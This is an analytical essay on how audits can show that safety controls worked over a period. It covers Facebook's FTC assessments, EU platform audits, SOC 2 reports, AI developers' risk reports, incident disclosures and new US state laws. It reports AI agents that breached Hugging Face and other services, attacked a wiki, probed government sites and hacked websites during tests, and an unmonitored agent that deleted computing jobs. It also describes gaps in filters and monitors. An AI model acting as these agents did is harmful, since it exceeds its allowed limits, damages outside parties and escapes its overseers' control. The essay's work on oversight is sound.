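In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. Its order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an independent assessor to examine it every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify that the privacy controls had worked well enough throughout the reporting period to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Few other public precedents are as similar to a period report on AI safety controls.

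PwC's report for 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls had worked throughout. In December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had collected the data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also gathered information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Facebook told Kogan and the firm to delete the data, but didn't tell the users. The public version of PwC's report, which is heavily redacted, doesn't mention any of this.

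PwC has a partial defence, because Kogan collected most of the data in 2014, before the period began, and Facebook stopped apps from gathering friends' data in this way in spring 2015. An assessor who tested that restriction in 2016 could truthfully have reported that it worked. But Facebook learned of the leak and chose its response during the period. An assessor asking whether Facebook protected users' information would want to know what it did about developers who had already taken some of that information.

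The audit probably fell short mainly because of its criteria and evidence. PwC tested the controls that Facebook's managers had described in their own assertion, so it could confirm that each control operated without checking whether together they kept data away from people like Kogan. Facebook also paid PwC, but no public evidence shows that the fee affected the result.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and tightened the assessments. Assessors must now gather their own facts and do their own sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. These changes suggest the FTC thought the old assessments relied too much on the company's word.

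### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes a broader approach. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations under the act, such as handling complaints promptly, explaining how it recommends posts and reducing risks to children. The company then publishes the report. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that critics have often questioned whether platforms' own data are complete, which is one reason for wanting outside checks.

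Each report covers a stated period, but the periods differ. Google's (2025) report for its Play app store covers 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025, while X's (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. For each obligation, the auditor either gives an opinion (positive, positive with comments, or negative) or declines to conclude. If an opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends what to fix and, where it makes sense, by when.

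The second round of audit reports under the Digital Services Act, from 2025, looked better than the first. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 79% of opinions on individual obligations were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. KPMG audits TikTok under the act, so it has a stake in the audit system. The percentages for the three kinds of opinion add up to 100%, so they leave out obligations on which auditors declined to reach a conclusion. Four platforms were new in the second round, which makes it harder to say how much any one company improved.

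The overall verdicts were much harsher. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive opinion, Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. Among the 19, the overall verdict alone does little to distinguish services with a few late notices from those with serious failings.

The audits uncovered plain breaches. Platforms must promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision, and the share of auditors who gave negative opinions on this obligation rose from 15% to 43%. Negative opinions fell to zero for the rules on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Auditors may find it easier to fail a company for a missing notice than for an algorithm, although KPMG attributes the fall to better disclosure by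 the platforms.

### What the auditors left out

Auditors have often declined to examine subjects that regulators were already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including assessing and reducing systemic risks (broad harms to society that a platform can cause). EY reasoned that the European Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen, though it also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the Digital Services Act that allows auditors to withhold conclusions in this way.

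The audits still fail to cover everything they should. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third round of reports, which companies were still publishing in December 2026. KPMG didn't assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left seven subjects out of its audit of the online shop Shein. It says it couldn't get all the relevant information because the Commission's evidence is confidential.

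That is a reason to warn readers that the Commission may know more, but a weaker reason to give no conclusion, because auditors never see everything. FTI Consulting audited X during an open investigation in the first round and still reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. X was the only company to receive negative opinions on systemic risk that year, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). In 2026 FTI also found that the online marketplace AliExpress hadn't shown that its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough, while AliExpress rated its own fraud risk as "very low".

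Holznagel also criticises the criteria. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but doesn't define the word. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. EY had agreed in its contract not to interpret the law, so it accepted such definitions from Facebook's managers and checked whether Facebook followed its own reading of the act. EY had some reason to leave legal interpretation to the courts, and the reports at least disclose the definitions. But an AI developer that wrote its own definition of "timely" review could pass the same kind of audit with a very slow monitor.

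Weak testing made this worse. Large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook didn't preserve users' choice of this feed, but EY's report didn't mention the problem. A tester with a phone and a dummy account could probably have found it in a day. EY had too little evidence, and it also had no clear standard to test against because it hadn't defined what a real choice required.

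### Algorithms that changed during the year

Platforms change their recommender systems all the time, so an audit of a full year should cover more than one version. In the first round, the large accounting firms mostly avoided the issue. EY inspected documents and code for YouTube's recommender and confirmed that its main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But EY declined to give any assurance about how well YouTube had designed its algorithms, how they ran or how YouTube monitored them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements for TikTok and LinkedIn.

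If YouTube had changed its recommender in October to promote more harmful videos, EY's opinion wouldn't have covered the effect of the change. Checking the code against the public description in March, for example, would establish only that they matched then. EY's explanation was that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely, which Holznagel argues is a reason to test them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the firms lacked the technical competence the act requires of auditors or didn't want to be liable for a judgement that nobody yet knows how to make.

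KPMG's study of the second round gives some indication of how auditors deal with change. Auditors criticised some platforms for keeping poor records of changes to their ad-targeting settings, and asked for better documentation of the risks of new products. No platform's controls on recommender systems were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone, so auditors also tested the results directly. Readers cannot tell from these findings which version of an algorithm was running on which days.

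Google's report on Play handles one kind of change well by using a separate label for partial failures that Google repaired during the audit period or under the plan that followed the previous audit. The label doesn't give dates, but it shows that Google fell short for part of the year, which a year-end "compliant" would have hidden.

A clean audit and a regulator's finding can also be hard to reconcile. According to KPMG, every opinion X received on an individual obligation in the second round was positive or positive with comments, although the overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X because its public database of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The auditor may have tested a later, better version of the database than the one that led to the fine, but outsiders can't tell without the dates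 of each version and each test.

### The SOC 2 quality dispute

The platform audits produced hundreds of pages that critics could read, but SOC 2 reports are mostly private. The 2026 dispute about SOC 2 was over whether some auditors had done much work at all. Companies often prepare for a SOC 2 audit with software that collects records from their systems and supplies template policies and lists of controls. Some vendors promise a fast, cheap report.

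In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's magazine *Journal of Accountancy*, accountants who perform the audits warn that the reports risk losing their credibility. The AICPA has also published guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the same magazine, explains that firms are doing more of these audits and that reviewers need to identify the risks this brings.

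In April 2026 the AICPA addressed the business arrangements between auditors and software vendors. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) summarises the AICPA's message that a report is valuable only if the auditor's scope, timing, evidence and conclusions stay independent of any commercial deal. A vendor might send an accounting firm 300 clients a year, for example, and could send the next 300 elsewhere if the firm qualified too many opinions or asked for too much extra evidence. That would give the vendor more power over the auditor than any single client has.

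Templates can also make the evidence less reliable. A company might adopt a standard control that says managers review users' access every quarter, but never do the reviews. An auditor who examined the company's own records would notice, but one who accepted the software's output and reused wording from an earlier report might miss it.

Vendors have a reasonable defence, and the AICPA accepts part of it. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* acknowledges that their technology has made some of the work more efficient. Software can also check a setting every day, while a person might check it on a few days a year. Similar wording doesn't prove that an auditor cut corners, because two small companies that use the same cloud provider may have the same controls.

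The AICPA's warnings describe risks, so they are weaker evidence than the PCAOB's inspection results. No public regulator publishes comparable deficiency rates for SOC 2 audits, so customers have to judge each report themselves. They can start by checking whether the auditor's tests refer to the audited company's own systems, staff and records, or are generic enough to fit any company's report.

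## What do frontier AI developers publish now, and what time does it cover?

Frontier developers publish a lot about safety, but little of it explains how their controls worked over a given period. System cards describe a model at release. Safety frameworks set out what a company intends to do. Incident reports come out after someone has noticed a failure. Anthropic's recurring Risk Report comes closest to covering a period. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

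### How long does a system card stay accurate?

A system card usually combines test scores, findings from outside testers and the developer's judgement of the risk. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, in June 2026. Their card (Anthropic, 2026) has a changelog, which gives some idea of how such a document changes after publication.

On 25 June Anthropic corrected the card's summary, which had rated alignment risk as "low" when the body rated it "very low". Alignment risk here means the risk of catastrophe from a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also withdrew a claim that it had changed how it graded one test, because the published scores came from runs without that change. In another entry, it clarified that certain concerns in the card relate to an earlier version of some safeguards.

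In August Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low", and it repeated the new rating in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A customer who had saved the corrected June card would still have the old rating.

A public changelog is much better than silent edits, but these entries mostly fix the description of the launch.

### What do safety frameworks promise?

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most set capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company promises to add certain safeguards before releasing it. The frameworks describe what each company plans to do, so readers need another document to find out whether it did.

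The table compares five developers. Anthropic's entry reflects its July 2026 policy. For the other four, the columns on testing and halting come from METR's December 2025 comparison, so they may not reflect later revisions. The last column relies on The Next Web's statement about Anthropic's rivals.

| Developer | Safety framework | Timetable for testing models? | Conditions for halting deployment? | Recurring public report on safeguards |
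|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Yes, results due in each Risk Report | Some, depending on what competitors do | Every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Yes | Yes | None comparable by August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | None comparable by August 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes | None comparable by August 2026 |
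| xAI | Risk Management Framework | None that METR found | Yes | None comparable by August 2026 |

A "yes" in this table can stand for a fairly weak promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the wording of all twelve frameworks in more detail. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

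The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are partly due to companies not adopting practices that others already use.

I wouldn't put much weight on small differences between companies.

The scoring involves judgement. The benchmark also builds on an earlier proposal that three of the study's authors helped make. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study.

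The finding about vague wording is more reliable because readers can check it against the quotations. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", without making clear who decides. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept such vague commitments. For example, xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". xAI could use none of them for six months without violating that statement, so an auditor would have no commitment to test.

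### Why do developers want flexible wording?

Developers mainly argue that they can't specify good safeguards far in advance. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as adaptable to different models while people's understanding of the risks is still developing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail, in advance, which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It also declines to guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

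Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. So since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

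Precise promises can also lead to worse work. Anthropic (2026) reports that its first policy called for evaluations every three months and that it finished one round three days late. The company believed the extra days had improved the tests, so it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. The change seems reasonable, but Anthropic could identify the delay as a shortfall only because its policy set a specific interval.

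These arguments are much stronger for plans than for reports about the past, because uncertainty about future models is no reason to be vague about past controls. A developer may not know in January which filter it will need in June, but by July it should know which filter it ran in June, on which products, and whether the filter ever stopped.

### What does an Anthropic Risk Report cover?

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. Each report must cover every model publicly available on its coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models that Anthropic decides could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

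Anthropic published the first report under this policy in February 2026. The second came out on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic used all 30 days. The previous year's pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) took longer, with an evidence cutoff of 20 August and a final version on 26 October.

The August report is 186 pages long and includes two unreleased models. Anthropic considers one of them, Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between the coverage date and publication, so when the report came out, customers were already using a model it didn't have to cover.

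Anthropic partly fills such gaps with separate analyses of individual models. Its policy requires such an analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company clarified that its red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers of the original version could easily have thought the test was broader.

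### One date, with some history attached

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about security, describes the report as covering February to July. That is only partly right. Under the policy, Anthropic describes the safeguards in place on the coverage date, discusses how effective they are and assesses the remaining risk. Those parts are a point-in-time report.

Other parts cover past events. Anthropic must discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed, or temporarily departed from what the previous report described. It must also review decisions to use riskier models internally between reports, and any goals it missed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements.

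This history is valuable, but Anthropic decides what counts as noteworthy, whereas ISAE 3402 auditors must report every exception they find. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a Risk Report to include tests of each control throughout the period, so a lapse that nobody has noticed won't appear.

That happened in February. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. This gap was similar to the hypothetical case of the monitor that was off for 15 days, but it lasted eleven months.

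Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could investigate afterwards. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people had sent, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

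This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but its strength depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag would help to estimate that.

Anthropic had published its February report while the filters were still off. It now acknowledges that it hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it has retroactively raised its assessment of the chemical and biological weapons risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also writes that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

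### How strong is the evidence about monitoring?

According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors reviewed some kinds of internal agent traffic in full but only a small sample of others, and some employees' use fell outside automated monitoring. In one case, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

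Publishing the sampling rates is an improvement on claiming to have "robust monitoring", but the rates only describe how Anthropic set up the monitor. To judge whether the monitor worked from February to July, readers would also need to know whether the rates changed and how often the monitor failed to run.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) is grateful for the disclosures, though he finds some of them alarming. He doubts Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because its models had reached the internet and hacked real websites during tests, and Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The objection is a good one because Anthropic's low estimate of the risk depends partly on its ability to detect problems, and it failed to detect this one for months.

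### Who reviewed the Risk Reports?

METR reviewed the February report's section on the risks of AI systems automating research and development, with access to additional non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, written in anticipation of changes that Anthropic planned to make to the public report. So outside review had some effect. But METR was assessing an argument about risk, which is different from checking whether a filter ran every day.

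The August report had no outside review. Anthropic's policy requires one only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and redacts so much that readers can't properly judge the conclusions. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to request a review, but it hadn't used that power.

Anthropic used Mythos 5 to review the draft, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. It described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for redacting an important incident in full. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It deserves credit for doing so, but a review by Anthropic's own model is not an independent check on the company's claims about its models.

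The policy also promises that, roughly once a year, a third party will review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review would cover a past period, but it would assess procedures rather than outcomes. Anthropic could pass by publishing its reports on time and consulting the right people, even if a monitor had been off for part of the year.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI's incidents that summer show how much can happen between scheduled documents. On 20 July the company reported that an internal model designed to work for long stretches had taken unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI had paused access, added a monitor that reviews a model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access "several weeks ago".

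That last statement covers a period, which is unusual and welcome, but OpenAI gave no dates for the pause or the return. It also reported that when OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour, but it didn't give the number of cases or the share caught.

On the same day, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The statement about safeguards may have been true, since it concerned one model under limited internal access. But readers of the 20 July report would not have known that OpenAI was dealing with a much more serious failure.

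| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions by a long-running internal model | At least several weeks before 20 July | During internal use; OpenAI gave no date | 20 July, from OpenAI |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role by 30 July |
| Attack on a wiki | Weeks or more before the press report | Weeks before the press report, according to employees | Early September, from Reuters |

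Hugging Face told the public about the breach four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI didn't notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. The first account was also incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that by 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had accessed accounts at four other services.

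In the wiki case, OpenAI seems to have chosen to delay disclosure. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but didn't say when it had learned of the attack. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. A standard would help, but OpenAI could have given the date without one.

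Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites over the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

A period report from OpenAI for July to December could have listed the incidents together, with the dates when each began, ended and came to OpenAI's attention, and stated whether the list was complete. With separate announcements, readers have to work this out themselves. The report wouldn't have replaced timely warnings, because Hugging Face's users would have had to wait until 2027 to read it.

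Anthropic's incident reports have had the same problem. After the company disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests, it said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked what time period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm there were no other incidents. Without the time period, readers can't tell whether the three incidents happened over a month or a year.

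Anthropic later searched far more widely, scanning 481 million transcripts and selecting 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even so, it took until August to find an incident from January. Legal duties to report incidents generally begin when a company learns of them, as The Next Web points out, so Anthropic had nothing it could have reported during those seven months.

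## What do laws and public commitments require, and how often?

Most of the main laws and public commitments on frontier AI in the United States and the European Union require a developer to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model. None requires a developer to show the public that its safety controls worked over a set period. An Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, but doesn't specify what period the audit must cover. The EU's code of practice requires developers to review a past period, but they do the review themselves and report to a regulator.

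Three US states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers modelled their act largely on the other two, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which Illinois defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

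| Instrument | Who must act | What, and how often | Who sees it | Who checks | Evidence about controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; report with each new model; summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another schedule | Public, except the summaries, which go to the state | No required auditor; the attorney general can sue | Description; assessments at release |
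| California SB 813 (enacted 2026) and AB 1405 (a bill) | Outside assessors, not developers | Rules for organisations and people who assess AI | Depends on the assessment | Independent verification organisations (SB 813); enrolled auditors (AB 1405) | Depends on the assessment |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; report with each new model; risk assessments sent to the state | Framework and model reports are public | No required auditor; the attorney general can sue | Description; assessments at release |
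| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Framework, model reports and a redacted audit report are public; summaries go to the state | Independent auditor; the attorney general can sue | Description; assessments at release; audit of compliance with no stated period |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that have signed it | Framework assessment at least every 12 months; model report updates at least every six months, with exemptions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get summaries | AI Office; outside evaluators in some cases | Description; tests; the developer's own account of failures to follow its framework |
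| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal checks, outside assessment and board oversight, with no set frequency | A committee of each company's board | External auditor or evaluator | Whether controls are "operating as intended", with no stated period |

### Reports at release, and summaries in between

Under the state laws, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. In Illinois, a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, so the law mostly requires what developers already do. If a developer relaxes a filter after deployment without substantially modifying the model, it doesn't have to publish a new report. It must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but the framework may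 not be detailed enough to mention the filter.

The main regular report between releases covers models that a company uses internally. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Illinois has nearly the same rule.

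These summaries could be valuable, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, not through a product. But developers have to summarise only "any assessment" they have made. The rule doesn't require a new assessment each quarter, or evidence that particular controls worked. A developer whose monitor failed for two weeks in August could send an accurate summary in September that didn't mention the monitor.

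The public can't read the summaries either. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Some secrecy makes sense, but lawmakers could have required a short public version.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, a bill introduced in February 2025, would have required developers to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days and hire an auditor every year. SB 315 requires the yearly audit but not the public 90-day reports.

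### What must EU signatories update?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for potential large-scale harm. A company that signs this chapter gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a framework and a report on each such model.

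The company must then assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or staff aren't following it. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework since the previous assessment, the reasons for them, and any corrections needed. Of the instruments in the table, this one comes closest to requiring a period report, because the assessment covers a period with a start and an end and lists the failures within it.

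However, the developer compiles the list itself. During the eleven months when Anthropic's filters weren't running on contractors' traffic, even an honest assessment by the company would have omitted the gap. The code also doesn't require the kind of year-round testing that might have found it.

For a company's most capable models, the code also requires an updated model report at least every six months. The company can skip a six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model about as safe as one it has already assessed. But it must still update the report whenever it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because people have found a new way around a filter.

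Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A regulator might therefore receive two updates in a year without the public seeing either.

### Which failures count as incidents?

The states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The developer must include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, but does not have to state how long a control had been failing.

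The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Act limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

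The breach of Hugging Face might not have met this definition. That would probably have depended on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and on how much that increased the risk of catastrophe. A monitor that stopped working for 15 days wouldn't count unless something much worse happened as a result. The EU code's list is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, on which companies have five days to make a first report.

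President Trump's AI task force told AI labs in October 2026 to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Starting in 2029, Illinois will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incident reports each year. Readers may learn how many incidents the state reviewed, but not whose controls failed.

### What must an Illinois auditor conclude?

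From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also explain in the report its methods and what information it reviewed.

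An auditor can easily check much of section 10 from dated documents, including whether the developer published its framework, reviewed it within the year and sent its summaries to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also says the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident.

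But section 10 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to reviewing every agent action within an hour, the auditor has to check whether it did, and a 15-day outage becomes a breach. If the framework just describes a general approach to monitoring, the auditor has little to test. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use, but the Act doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them.

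Developers have a reason to promise less if they can be fined for failing to comply with their own frameworks. A company's lawyers may prefer "we may review agent actions" to "we review every action within an hour". Stelling and colleagues had found a lot of vague wording in frameworks before Illinois passed its law.

The Act also leaves "substantially" and "material" undefined. If the monitor worked for 96% of the year, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and leave out the outage as immaterial, while another might report it as a material deviation. Under ISAE 3402, the international standard for suppliers' controls, an auditor who found the outage in testing would have to report it whether or not it was material.

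The assessment of internal controls could go further, because controls include monitors and filters as well as management structures. The Act specifically mentions whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to be responsible. It doesn't specify a level of assurance, or whether the auditor must assess how controls are designed or how they operated. One auditor could read the monitoring policy in November, interview the executive in charge and judge the controls as they stood that week. Another could test logs from every month. Both might satisfy the Act, but only the second would have much chance of noticing an outage in August.

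The Act requires a yearly audit, but it doesn't require the period each audit covers to begin where the last one ended, or set a deadline for finishing. A developer could hire an auditor in December 2028, receive the report in June 2029 and publish it in July, 18 months after the audit duty began. An auditor who instead finished in February 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine, because the duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028.

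The best argument that the Act requires evidence over a period is its instruction to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". An auditor who followed this closely would state the dates covered and test controls throughout that period, as auditors do for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. But US accountants normally use the term "generally accepted auditing standards" for audits of financial statements, and it isn't obvious which standards would apply to audits under the Act. The state could settle this by issuing guidance, or auditors could agree on a standard before 2028.

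The Act is fairly strong in other respects. It entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. It is less clear whether a business partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count as a financial interest.

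A developer may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to review documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor with no notes or copies would find it hard to justify a conclusion if someone challenged it a year later.

In Illinois, the developer must publish the auditor's report and a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could threaten security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The yearly Digital Services Act audits also become public, and critics have used them to identify what auditors declined to examine. Readers of the Illinois reports could do the same with the auditor's account of its methods, if developers don't redact too much of it.

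### Who is qualified to do the audits?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. They have a point, since accountants rarely know how to test AI models and AI evaluators often don't know how to test controls. But the Act lets an auditor employ or contract with technical experts, so an accounting firm could work with an organisation such as METR. Agreeing on the audit criteria may be harder than finding people to do the audit.

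California's SB 813, which addresses who may act as an assessor, became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes it as a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models, their risks and their safeguards. The Illinois law requires developers to hire an assessor, but this description of SB 813 mentions no such requirement.

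An earlier version of SB 813 would also have addressed the missing criteria. It would have created a state commission to publish standards and procedures for AI auditors, with minimum standards for legal compliance and higher ones for safety, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. The commission would also have set procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that auditors of certain AI systems enrol with the state and that people be able to report an auditor's misconduct online. Such rules could discourage careless auditing, but enrolled auditors would still need a clear standard for what "working" means.

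### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits. Each company commits to:

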